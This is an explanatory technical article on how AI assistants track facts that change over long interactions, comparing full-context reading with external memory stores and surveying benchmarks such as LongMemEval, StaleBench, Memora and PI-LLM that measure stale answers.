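# Keeping track of changing facts over long interactions: context windows and external memory stores

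## What it takes to keep a fact up to date

People who use an AI assistant for weeks or months tell it facts that later change, such as their address, a deadline or their best race time. A *knowledge update* is a statement that changes the value of a fact stated earlier. The value that holds now is the *current value*, and the one it replaced is a *superseded value*. A *stale answer* gives a superseded value as if it still held. Developers have two broad ways to avoid stale answers. They can give the language model the whole conversation along with the question, or they can keep facts in a separate store that software writes to, searches and updates as the conversation goes on.

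A small example shows most of the difficulty of keeping a fact up to date. A user tells an assistant that their best time over 5 km is 27:12, mentions months later that they have beaten it with 25:50, and later still asks for their 5K personal best. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) uses this example to argue that a memory built on search will typically return 27:12, because the earlier message states the time as a plain fact and the later one mentions it only in passing. The same two times appear in an item from LongMemEval, a widely used test of assistant memory. A page displaying the test by Hindsight, a software vendor, dates the remarks only a week apart, on 23 and 30 May 2023, and in the second remark the user hopes to beat "my personal best time of 25:50". Hindsight's own system answered the item correctly.

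### How a model gets at earlier statements

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the text, counted in tokens, that the model can read at once when it produces an answer. Anthropic's developer guide, *Context windows*, explains that each message and reply is added to the earlier text, and the model processes all of it again at the next turn. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages. The window of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model released in September 2026, is five times that size.

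Within the window, the model reads by *attention*. For each new token, it computes a score for every earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j that the model can read. The model then blends the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. (A real model does this many times in parallel in each of its layers.) Since exp(sᵢ) is never zero, a superseded value that is still in the window always keeps some weight. The formula itself also doesn't favour the later of two statements, so any such preference has to come from the scores, which the model learned to compute in training. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, adds that as the window fills, the weights are spread over more text and the model focuses less on any single piece.

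Long use of an assistant also consists of separate conversations, called *sessions*. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a history as a series of dated sessions in order. *Full-context reading* means putting the entire history in the context window and asking the question. The longer histories in *LongMemEval* run to 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens, too many for even a million-token window.

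The alternative is an *external memory store*, a set of records kept outside the context window. Software copies selected records into the window when the model needs them. A record may be a whole session, a single exchange or a short extracted fact such as "5K best: 27:12". Wu and colleagues divide the work into indexing (turning sessions into records), retrieval (collecting the most relevant records) and reading (using them to answer).

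Retrieval usually selects the records closest in meaning to the question. A separate neural network converts each record into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network has been trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The question is converted the same way, and software compares its embedding with every record's, commonly by treating the two lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The software then returns the *k* closest records, the operation that *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, lists as the basic one. Some stores use keyword search instead, or in addition, which ranks records by the words they share with the question.

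### Four steps at which the new value can be lost

After the user mentions 25:50, the system has to detect the change, record it, retrieve it and use it instead of the old value when the assistant answers.

Updates are hard to notice because people seldom announce them. Wu and colleagues built this into their test sessions, where a simulated user who has bought a car mentions it only in passing while asking for help with insurance. The 5K time likewise comes up in a remark about endurance training, so a program that extracts facts could reasonably note "wants to run faster" and leave out the time. Qin and Lu describe a sum of money that rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home. Their 4-billion-parameter extraction model captured neither figure, while a 35-billion-parameter model captured both, so a stronger model does help at this step.

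Recording a change means attaching the new value to the right old one. If the store has an entry for "5K PB" and the new remark produces an entry for "personal best over 5 km", it holds two facts that both appear current. Qin and Lu's extractor created 346 entries, before any merging, from a stream of statements about 239 distinct attributes. The opposite mistake is to merge too freely, so that a new 10 km time overwrites the 5 km one. When Wu and colleagues tried commercial products in August 2024, ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, and Coze, another assistant with a memory, often failed to record what users had told it indirectly.

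Embedding similarity does not reliably show whether a new statement repeats a stored one or contradicts it. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Restatements of a fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.800 to the original, and contradictions 0.812. Contradictions can score this high because changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" alters one small part of a sentence, whereas rewording the sentence alters most of it. With only 32 restatements and 22 contradictions, the difference between the averages means little, but the scores overlap heavily. Even at the best similarity cut-off, a third of the pairs marked as restatements were something else.

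A system can fail to find a fact even when it is stored correctly. *Keep It InMind* (2026) concentrates on memories that are needed to answer a question but don't resemble it. Suppose the user asks what pace to hold on Sunday to be sure of a new record. The answer depends on their 5 km time of 25:50, but the question doesn't mention a 5 km time, and seeing the connection takes some knowledge of running. Similarity search lacks that knowledge, and the model that has it is used only after the search is over.

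The remaining step is choosing the current value over outdated ones, which Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested in isolation in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave a model four numbered statements, told it that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones, and asked 74 questions about facts that had changed. In one condition, the four were the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement took the place of one of the unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from 100% correct to 44.6%, and all 41 of its errors were the outdated value. The larger Qwen3-14B fell only to 87.8%. Poikarayil and colleagues note that the outdated values were often true in the real world and the new ones invented. A statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, for example, conflicts with what a model has probably learned in training. The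 pull of the old value may well be weaker for facts that no model has learned in training, such as a stranger's running times.

Sometimes the values themselves show which is newer. A personal best can only improve, so a reader who sees 27:12 and 25:50 can pick the lower without knowing the dates, and Hindsight's system relied partly on this. Similarly, higher software version numbers are usually newer. When Yadav required a 7-billion-parameter model to answer from a store that held both old and new values, it gave the outdated one for 15% of questions about version numbers, against 35% to 40% for three other kinds of software change. Each of these tests had only 20 to 30 questions, but the pattern is what one would expect. It means that a personal best is easier to keep up to date than most facts, such as an address, where the old and new values don't show which came first.

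A model that reads the full context doesn't need to record the fact or rely on a search that could miss the message containing the update. But it still has to detect that the fact has changed, locate the new value and use it instead of the old one, all while producing the answer.

### Relevance does not settle which value is current

Good search is not enough to find the current value of a fact, because outdated statements match the question as well as current ones. *ConvMemory v3* (2026) summarizes the problem as "Relevance is not validity". For example, the question "what is my 5K personal best?" names the fact but not its value, so it matches every statement of the user's personal best, old or new.

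*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search returns outdated information, using 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for or who chairs an organisation. The store kept every version of each fact. Search by embeddings ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions, and keyword search did so for 59.2%. The top result was about something else in fewer than 1% of cases, so both methods almost always found the right fact but had no means of telling its versions apart. With about two versions of each fact in the store, 53% is roughly what picking one at random would give.

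Embedding search can do worse than random at ranking the current version of a fact first. Writers tend to introduce a person by full name and use a short form afterwards. When Murshed rewrote all the later statements that way, embedding search put the current version first for only 11.1% of questions, down from 46.4%, because the question and the oldest statement both used the full name. Murshed generated these sentences from templates, and real conversation is messier, but the 5K case also has a clear first statement that resembles the question and an offhand later one that doesn't.

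Retrieving more records makes it more likely that the current value is among them, but the old value is usually retrieved too. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) found that embedding search retrieved the current value for almost every question, along with obsolete versions that were just as close in meaning. When the store did not group its statements by fact, 70.3% of the prompts built from it contained a superseded value. The benchmark deliberately revises 80% of its facts, far more than would change in most people's lives, so this figure is best read as showing what happens to facts that do change.

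*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for leaving a statement out of the model's view: it may be irrelevant to the question, or a later statement may have replaced it. Similarity to the question helps identify only the first. The second depends on how two statements relate, and *ConvMemory v3* adds that it also depends on which fact is at issue, because a message that updates someone's employer may leave their home town unchanged. Dates help a great deal, but sorting by date is not enough. If the user's latest message about 5 km races gives a target of 24:00, the newest time in the history is that target, not a personal best.

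### Two design choices

Some part of the system, then, has to decide that 25:50 replaces 27:12. Qin and Lu classify existing designs by when the system makes that decision and whether it keeps or erases the old value. The system can decide at *write time*, when the change arrives, or at *question time*, when somebody asks.

| Design | When it settles the current value | What it does with the superseded value |
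|---|---|---|
| Full-context reading | Question time | Keeps it |
| Retrieval store | Question time | Keeps it |
| Self-edited notes (MemGPT) | Question time | Keeps it |
| Overwriting store (Mem0) | Write time | Erases it |
| Dated fact graph (Zep) | Write time | Keeps it |

P-Mem, Qin and Lu's own system, belongs with Zep in the last row. The row for self-edited notes also follows their classification, but it is the most debatable, because a model that changes its note from 27:12 to 25:50 resolves the conflict in the note when it makes the edit, even if the old message survives elsewhere.

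Deciding which fact is current at write time is simpler because the statement that has just arrived is the newer one, so the software doesn't have to work out the order later from search results. It also decides only once. But it does so before any question has been asked, and if it misses the remark about 25:50, it will keep presenting 27:12 as current. Waiting until question time lets the model use the question and the original wording, but it must then decide again for every question and may not always decide the same way.

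Erasing the old best time of 27:12 ensures that the system can't give it as a stale answer. But the system also can't answer "what was my best before that?", and it can't restore the old time if the user later reports that the course for the 25:50 run was short.

No design in the table erases the old value without first determining the current one. Few people would build such a design on purpose, but it can happen by accident. Anthropic notes that a chat interface may manage its window on a "first in, first out" basis, so that the oldest text drops out as new text comes in. Such a window will eventually lose the 27:12, but it will just as readily lose an address that the user gave once, in the first session, and that has never changed.

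## Testing whether a system kept the latest value

A test of whether a system keeps up with changes needs a history in which a fact changes, a question that depends on the change, and a rule for scoring the response. LongMemEval, the source of the 5K item, provides all three, and many developers of memory systems report scores on it.

### How LongMemEval works

Wu and colleagues started from a list of 164 topics a user might talk about, such as pets, commuting or job promotions. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph about an imaginary user and proposed questions with answers. Human experts kept about 5% of the proposals and edited most of those. The finished test has 500 questions. Some are about a detail from one session, some require combining information from several sessions, some depend on dates, and 78 concern knowledge updates. Thirty questions, spread over these categories,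 have a false premise, and the right response is to say that the user never gave the information.

The experts broke each answer into separate statements and put each statement in its own conversation. For the 5K question, one conversation contains the time 27:12 and another contains 25:50. One language model played the user, who mentioned the fact only in passing, and another played the assistant. People then checked every conversation, edited roughly 70% of them, and made sure that none revealed a statement that belonged in another.

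Software inserts these conversations into a longer history. Half of the filler sessions are simulated chats about other topics, and the rest come in equal parts from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two public collections of conversations with AI models. Wu and colleagues chose filler that would not conflict with the evidence, since a stray running time could make the reference answer wrong. Real histories can contain such conflicts, and a LongMemEval score gives little information about how a system handles them. Unless a question needs particular dates, the software assigns the sessions random dates in May 2023, which is probably why the user's two 5K times are only a week apart.

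The same 500 questions come with histories of two sizes. A LongMemEval-S history has about 115,000 tokens. Qin and Lu count an average of 47.7 sessions per question, of which only 1.9 contain evidence. A LongMemEval-M history has 1.5 million tokens. In a third, *evidence-only setting*, which the papers call "oracle", the model sees only the sessions that contain the answer.

Wu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to mark responses. It is given the question, the reference answer and the system's response, and outputs yes or no. Its instructions differ by type of question. On 60 responses to update questions, its marks matched those of human experts every time.

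Wu and colleagues also ran a pilot in August 2024. Annotators typed short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and then asked 97 questions, each in a new session. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly using GPT-4o and its memory feature, whereas the same model answered 92% correctly when given the complete history. ChatGPT scored higher, 71%, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so using a stronger model did not make up for what the memory feature lost. Full-context reading also became less accurate as histories grew. GPT-4o answered 87% of the 500 questions correctly in the evidence-only setting and 61% with S histories.

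Those results cover all question types, not just updates, and are now mainly of historical interest. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) gave complete S histories to Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on local hardware, and it answered 92.8% of the 500 questions correctly. The judge was a newer model, GPT-5.5, but a change of judge is unlikely to explain a 32-point rise.

### What the update score leaves out

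For update questions, the judge's instructions count a response that includes earlier information as correct "as long as the updated answer is the required answer". This is sensible for a response such as "25:50, down from 27:12". But a judge could also pass "I have 27:12 and 25:50 for you", which leaves the user to work out which time is current. The rule was still in use in October 2026, when *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed the benchmark's own marking protocol.

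A yes-or-no mark also lumps different failures together. Suppose that two assistants each get 70% of update questions right. On the other 30%, one admits that it doesn't know, while the other confidently gives the old value. The second is worse, because its user has no reason to check. The *stale-answer rate* captures the difference:

stale-answer rate = questions answered with a superseded value as if it were current ÷ all questions about changed facts

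*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports a similar figure, the old-answer rate, alongside accuracy. Testers need both the superseded and current values to compute such a rate. LongMemEval's earlier evidence sessions contain the superseded values, so anyone can label them afterwards, but software can't always match them easily. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* could match them automatically for only 32 of the 78 questions, those in which the old and current values both appear word for word and differ.

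Another limit is how few times the facts change. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) note in *From Recall to Forgetting* that LongMemEval spreads an update over at most two sessions, which leaves room for an original value and one change. A system can then succeed by avoiding the first value it received. This strategy fails when a fact has a longer *revision chain*, the ordered series of values it has taken. For example, if a user has moved house three times, ruling out the first address still leaves two old addresses as well as the current one.

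LongMemEval's measure of search quality also needs care, because it counts a search as successful only if it finds all the evidence, including the session with the old value. Wu and colleagues found that about 10% of correct answers followed a search that counted as failed. Most of these were answers to update questions for which the search had found the new value and missed the old one, which is the ideal result for someone who wants to know their current 5K best.

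There are also only 78 questions, so each is worth 1.28 percentage points. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/78) = 0.111, or 11 points either way. For a score of 85%, it is 1.96 × √(0.1275/78) = 0.079, or 8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

A tester who runs two systems on the same questions can compare them better by looking only at the questions where one was right and the other wrong. *Memory as Code* (2026) reports that its system beat the strongest rival by 10.26 points on updates, which is 8 of 78 questions. If its system won 8 of these disagreements and lost none, an exact test gives p = 0.008, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead. If it won 14 and lost 6, the lead is still 8 questions, but p is 0.12. The percentages are the same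 in both cases, so papers should publish the wins and losses.

Scores also vary between identical runs. When Yadav sent identical requests to the same model with the same random seed, between 1.5% and 2.3% of the marks changed, which amounts to one or two marks on 78 questions.

### Update scores in late 2026

By October 2026, several configurations had scored above 90% on updates. The table shows results on the 78 questions, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula when scores are near 100%. The top five rows come from Yadav, whose company sells MemStrata. Letta is a rival memory product. The token figures are limits on how much retrieved text the model could read. CogMem is Liao and colleagues' system. The last two rows come from *MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026).

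| System | History | Correct of 78 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemStrata, 24,000 tokens | S | 74 (94.9%) | 88–98% |
| MemStrata, 7,000 tokens | S | 73 (93.6%) | 86–97% |
| Letta, 100,000 tokens | S | 72 (92.3%) | 84–96% |
| MemStrata, 24,000 tokens | M | 71 (91.0%) | 83–96% |
| Letta, 8,000 tokens | S | 63 (80.8%) | 71–88% |
| CogMem | LongMemEval | 57 (73.1%) | 62–82% |
| MINDSET | S | 54 (69.2%) | 58–78% |
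| Embedding search | S | 50 (64.1%) | 53–74% |

The category no longer separates good systems. The top four rows lie within three questions of each other, even though one of them had to search histories more than ten times as long. It can still expose a weak configuration, as in the fifth row, although Yadav warns that the older runs may differ in more than the token limit. (The limit of 100,000 tokens is also misleading, because Letta's retrieved text averaged only about 24,000.)

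Answering models and judges differ between papers, so the bottom three rows don't show that CogMem and MINDSET are worse memories than Letta. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) keeps LongMemEval's original judge and instructions for this reason, and argues that later substitutions have made published scores incomparable. Yadav's results show how much marking alone can change a score. GPT-5.5 marked the same answers twice, once against the reference answer and once with the entire conversation available. On LongMemEval, the overall score rose from 92.6% to 95.0%, though the number of correct updates stayed at 74. On LoCoMo, another popular test, the overall score rose from 78% to 91%.

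Readers can check such results in two ways. The first is to find out what a "long context" baseline contained. Dutta and colleagues report 23% on updates for theirs, but they cut each history to its most recent 20,000 bytes, or perhaps 5,000 tokens. That is about 4% of an S history, so the figure doesn't measure full-context reading. The second is to check the arithmetic, since a score on 78 questions must be a whole number divided by 78. The 73.08% that Liao and colleagues report is 57 of 78, but two figures for stripped-down versions of their system, 56.67% and 48.10%, don't match any whole number out of 78. Those figures either come from a different set of questions or contain a mistake. *Fortunate Recall* withdraws an earlier figure, a 6.4-point gain on updates that couldn't be traced to any surviving record, and now reports a 6.4-point loss.

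The most important qualification is that the best run, which scored 74 of 78, did not use MemStrata's mechanism for marking old facts as replaced. Yadav had tested that mechanism on software facts in earlier work. In this run, the system retrieved dated passages from the original conversations and left the choice to the answering model. A system can therefore reach 95% on this test without recording which value is current.

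This may be enough when each fact has two values and the filler contains no competing information. There is more room for improvement on BEAM, a test with conversations of up to a million tokens. Yadav used 30 of its update questions, and MemStrata averaged 0.733 out of 1, the same as plain embedding search.

### What other tests add

LoCoMo consists of long conversations between two people, and most papers use ten of them. Yadav's evaluation has 1,540 questions in four categories: 841 about single facts, 321 about time, 282 that combine several facts and 96 that also need general knowledge. A fifth category, which papers often leave out, contains questions that a system should decline to answer. No category covers updates, and Uddin and colleagues count no questions that depend on an update or deletion. A high LoCoMo score is therefore not evidence that a system keeps facts current.

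The FactConsolidation task in MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark by Hu, Wang and McAuley, gives the system a long numbered list of short statements about the world, some of which contradict earlier ones. The system has to treat higher-numbered statements as newer and answer from them, even when the older statement is true in reality. Some questions need one statement, and others need a chain of several. Since the list states every change outright, the system doesn't have to notice a remark made in passing, so a wrong answer more likely comes from failing to find the newer statement or failing to prefer it. But as in the test by Poikarayil and colleagues, the model's training often supports the old value.

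Uddin and colleagues built Memora to test how well systems track facts that change often. It simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarter-long setting, users average 1,991 sessions each, and about 18% of the changes to memory are updates and 19% are deletions. A question in that setting depends on an average of 14.8 updates or deletions, and one depends on 94. Memora's 600 questions require the system to recall something, reason from several facts or recommend something that suits the user's present tastes.

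Each question comes with two checklists, one of current facts that the response must include and one of outdated facts that it must leave out. Three language models vote on every item. The score, called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

where MPA is the share of required facts present, FAA is the share of outdated facts absent, and λ is the number of outdated facts on the list divided by the total number of items on both lists. If the 5K question had one item on each list, λ would be ½. The table compares three ways of marking it, assuming that the judges count any mention of the old time against a response.

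| Response | LongMemEval | FAMA | Stale answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25:50" | Correct | 1 | No |
| "25:50, down from 27:12" | Correct | 0.5 | No |
| "27:12" | Wrong | 0 | Yes |
| "I don't know" | Wrong | 0 | No |

Unlike LongMemEval, FAMA penalizes a response that mixes old and new values. It can penalize a helpful mention of the past too heavily, and it gives a zero to both a stale answer and an admission of ignorance. It is best to report FAMA with a stale-answer rate.

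Deducting points for outdated facts can change how systems rank. When Uddin and colleagues counted only the required facts on the month-long histories, the memory systems MemoryOS and A-Mem scored 112.8 and 112.0 out of 300, ahead of a third, Nemori, at 105.4. After the deduction, Nemori was ahead with 90.0, while MemoryOS scored 84.4 and A-Mem 82.5. The average deduction for memory systems grew from 18.2 points for a week of history to 29.5 for a quarter of a year. For language models that read the history directly, it shrank from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to histories that no longer fitted in the context window, since a model can't repeat an outdated fact it never saw.

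Uddin and colleagues examined 75 wrong responses by hand, 25 from each of three tasks, and found that outdated memories were the main problem only in the recommendation task. They caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, such as a historical biography for someone who had moved on to contemporary fiction. Retrieving only some of the facts needed caused 18 of the 25 errors in the recall task and all 25 in the reasoning task.

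*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels the changes that should happen in memory during 403 scripted conversations: remembering a fact, forgetting it, updating it, inferring something from several clues, or a sequence of these. For an update, the label gives the old value, the new value and the user's exact words. The benchmark's 2,006 questions test separate parts of the task, such as identifying which message triggered a change, which of several addresses it affected, or what a form should now contain. When a user asks the assistant to delete a temporary password, the assistant should stop giving the password but still know the other facts from that conversation.

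Hao and colleagues ask every question twice, once with only the relevant conversation (about 2,600 tokens) and once with its parts scattered through about 61,000 tokens of other chat. Their results show that accuracy can fall without a rise in outdated answers. With the longer text, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 66.3%, while the share of its responses that used an old value in place of an updated one went from 3.3% to 3.0%. GPT-4o lost nearly six points of accuracy while its share of such responses fell from 4.5% to 1.6%, so the extra errors in both models were evidently of other kinds. Hao and colleagues say that their judge, also GPT-4o, is somewhat unstable, so small differences between these rates deserve little weight.

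StateMemBench, a newer benchmark, has 322 questions about changing facts, four times as many as LongMemEval has. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes its 190 scenarios of about 165 turns with one question each, and 44 of about 600 turns with three questions each. Another benchmark, STALE, focuses on memories that have expired.

### Finding the step that failed

A developer can't tell from a low score on any of these tests whether the system failed to detect, record, retrieve or use the new value. To find out, the developer can replace one part of the system with a perfect or fixed version and see how the score changes.

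Giving the model only the evidence sessions removes the irrelevant sessions and the need to search. On an update question, its input still contains both the old and new values, so a wrong answer means it failed to identify which one applied. The resulting score is not a firm upper limit, because Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score changed by up to 10 points depending on how they laid out the evidence and asked the model to work through it.

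A *resolved snapshot* goes further. The tester gives the model a list containing only the current value of each fact. The model no longer has to choose between old and new values, so any remaining errors have another cause, such as a misunderstood question or a wrong reference answer.

For a store, one easy experiment is to take the same records it retrieved, add their dates and sort them oldest first. If the score rises, the system was finding the current value but hadn't shown the model which record was newer. The tester can also inspect the store to check whether the new value is there, whether it is attached to the right fact, and whether the old value still appears current.

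Researchers can also hold the retrieved text constant and change the model. Yadav gave the same passages to three models, which answered 463, 462 and 449 of the 500 LongMemEval questions correctly. *Memory Echo* instead separates the steps in time. It asks questions before a correction and immediately after it, then asks 30 more while the system can read its memory but not write to it. These last questions test whether the old value comes back.

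Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer tests a store-based assistant on 200 questions about facts that have changed once:

| Condition (invented numbers) | Correct | Stale | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| System as built | 124 | 52 | 24 |
| Same records, dated and in order | 138 | 39 | 23 |
| Evidence only | 178 | 17 | 5 |
| Resolved snapshot | 192 | 0 | 8 |

The assistant's accuracy is 62% and its stale-answer rate is 26%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The developer then finds the new value in the store for 170 of the 200 questions. The search retrieved that value for 156 of those, and the model used it correctly for 124. So the assistant failed on 30 questions when writing to the store, 14 when searching it and 32 when using the retrieved value.

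Dates and ordering recover 14 of those 32 with almost no extra work. After that, the model gets 138 of 156 right (88%) when it has the current value, about the same as the 89% it gets with evidence only. A better prompt for the same model is therefore unlikely to gain much more, so the developer should work on the writing step. At the present success rate of 138 in 170, a perfect writing step would recover about 24 of the 30 lost answers, because the search and the model would lose the rest.

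The stale answers alone would have suggested the wrong fix. If the store never recorded the new value, the model has only the old one to give, and instructing it to prefer recent facts cannot help.

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* applies this kind of separation to real systems by examining the text a memory gives the model, before the model answers. In its controlled test, facts about people and projects change up to four times amid 1,000 unrelated messages. The store files each fact under a key, such as "Alex, stand-up time", and a new value under the same key retires the old one. When the keys were right, none of 1,200 prompts contained a superseded value.

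The next experiment deliberately introduced errors into the keys. When 5% of changes failed to reach the right key, 10% of prompts contained an old value, and when 20% failed, 37% of prompts did. Filing a change under another fact's key caused a different problem, because it retired a value that was still current. At an error rate of 5%, the current value was missing for 6.1% of questions, and at 20% it was missing for 22.5%. These wrong merges are harder to spot than missed changes. After a missed change, both values are in the prompt and the model may still pick the right one, but after a wrong merge the current value is not in the prompt at all.

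Because of that asymmetry, a simple rule produced better prompts than four language models, even though it gave a key to only 81% of the messages that needed one and each model gave a key to at least 98%. With the rule, 78% of prompts contained the current value and no old values or facts about the wrong person, compared with 56% to 64% with the models. The rule missed 245 messages but never misfiled one, while each model misfiled between 13 and 93. A developer who measured only how many changes each method caught would have chosen a model over the rule.

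Ordinary conversation was much harder because it has no ready-made list of keys. Of the 32 usable LongMemEval questions, no method put the old and new values under the same key in more than two, and between 59% and 72% of prompts contained the old value. The sample is too small to compare the methods, but it is enough to show that all of them rarely matched the keys.

Models often did not repeat an old value that was in the prompt. In one run of 240 questions with a store that ignored the keys, 154 prompts contained a superseded value. A 7-billion-parameter model repeated an old value in 45 responses, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 67. A larger model might do so even less often, which would make the fault harder to notice until a harder question exposed it. The same study also compared two of the repairs in the invented example. Telling the model to use the most recent dated line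 raised the share of correct responses from 62.9% to 65.4%. Letting keyword search return only facts that were still current raised it to 84.2%.

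## Leaving the whole history in the context window

When the whole history fits in the context window, no update can be lost in recording or retrieval, but the model has to pick out the last valid value again for every question. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) cites evidence that language models gather the relevant facts when they reach the question, rather than updating the current value as they read, as a person might. If so, each question about a fact that has changed thirty times requires the model to distinguish the current value from thirty plausible but outdated ones.

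### Many updates to the same fact

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier items make a newer one harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025) built a test of this for language models, called PI-LLM, in *Unable to Forget*. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: valley". There are 46 keys (the category names), and each takes between 3 and 400 different values, with the updates to different keys shuffled together. The model then gives the last value of every key, and its score is the share it gets right.

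Wang and Sun tested about 35 models, finishing in May 2025. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log₂(updates per key)

Here a and b differ between models, and each doubling of the number of updates lowers accuracy by about b points. Once a model's accuracy has started to fall, going from 4 updates to 8 therefore lowers it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Medium-sized and large models started at 100%. By 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero, while the large ones kept relatively high accuracy. Among 30 open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not.

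More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a constant length. The stream always had 46 keys with the same number of updates each, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. Neither the length nor the number of old values per key changed, so the drop came from having to report more facts at once. Users usually ask an assistant about one fact at a time, so PI-LLM's headline scores understate how well models would do in ordinary use.

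The order of the updates had an unexpected effect. When each key's updates were grouped in a single block, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some number of updates, which varied by model, and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. *PI-LLM Bench*, the test data page posted by giantfish-fly, puts the failure at 50 to 100 updates for most models with fewer than 600 billion parameters, in texts of under 25,000 tokens, and reports that people score above 99% on the task. It also suggests that shuffling helps because the last values then tend to fall near the end of the text, whereas in the block version 45 other blocks follow the first key's last value. A sudden failure is more dangerous for a developer than a gradual one because a test with slightly fewer updates would not reveal it.

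Telling the models to ignore old values did little. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream, and at 100 updates the gain was under 10 points. GPT-4.1 mini got worse. Wrong answers clustered around the instruction, with models often returning a value from just before it.

It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asks for all the current values, the assistant replies with invented ones, and a new user message introduces the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. But the method works by making the model discount everything before the exchange, so it would be a poor choice for an assistant that also needs to recall an address from the first session.

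### Recalling the first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams and asked two kinds of question about each. One asked for the latest value in a category and the other for the first. (Difficulty in recalling the first is *retroactive interference*, in which later items obscure earlier ones.)

With three values per category, the average model got about 94% of both the first and latest values right. With 300, it got 25% of the first values and only 3% of the latest. All 39 models did better on first values overall. In comparable experiments with people, newer items usually interfere with memory of older ones more than the reverse. However, the test somewhat favors first values, because the stream opens with all 46 of them, while the latest ones are scattered among other updates.

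Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model's accuracy over all the stream lengths in one score per question, with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly as good at one question as the other, so a strong preference for the first value isn't inevitable in a language model. Chattaraj and Raj suggest, based on the result for o1, an early reasoning model, that such models may be a poor fit for tracking facts that change, but that conclusion looks shaky. Both o1 and o4-mini, another reasoning model, scored exactly 22.0, which is what a model would get if it answered every question correctly with three values per category and none correctly with ten or more. Such a sudden collapse could mean that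 the models failed to produce usable answers. Across all the models, 42.5% of the errors on latest-value questions contained no value at all. When a wrong answer did contain a value, it was an old one from the right category about 98% of the time.

Chattaraj and Raj also disagree with Wang and Sun about model size, finding almost no relation between the number of parameters and recall of the latest value. They attribute this to their wider mix of model designs. They also had to estimate the sizes of the commercial models, which would make any relation harder to detect.

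### Length and the number of old values

Longer text makes models less reliable even when no fact changes. Chroma's *Context Rot* found this in 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation, on tasks as simple as repeating words. Chroma sells a database for retrieval, so it has an interest in the result. In a real history, length and the number of changes grow together, so separating their effects requires a test that varies one while holding the other fixed.

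In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) left the whole history in the context window as part of their Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM) benchmark. Its core is a set of 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes their preferred music, diet or way of learning, so that each dialogue contains between one and six old values. A program sets the values, their order and their distance from the question, and a language model writes only the wording. The program can therefore classify each answer as the current value, an old one, a value of some other preference, or something else.

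In a simpler companion test, Guo and colleagues reassigned one variable several times among unrelated lines and asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B for its value. Without old values, the model was almost always right at every length. With them, its accuracy was:

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Length matters when the text contains old values, but the number of old values matters more over this range. Of the model's 333 errors in the whole test, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o stayed accurate for longer but showed the same pattern. In 320-line texts with 64 old values, it answered 43 of 50 questions correctly, and all seven errors were old values. It made no errors on texts of the same length without old values.

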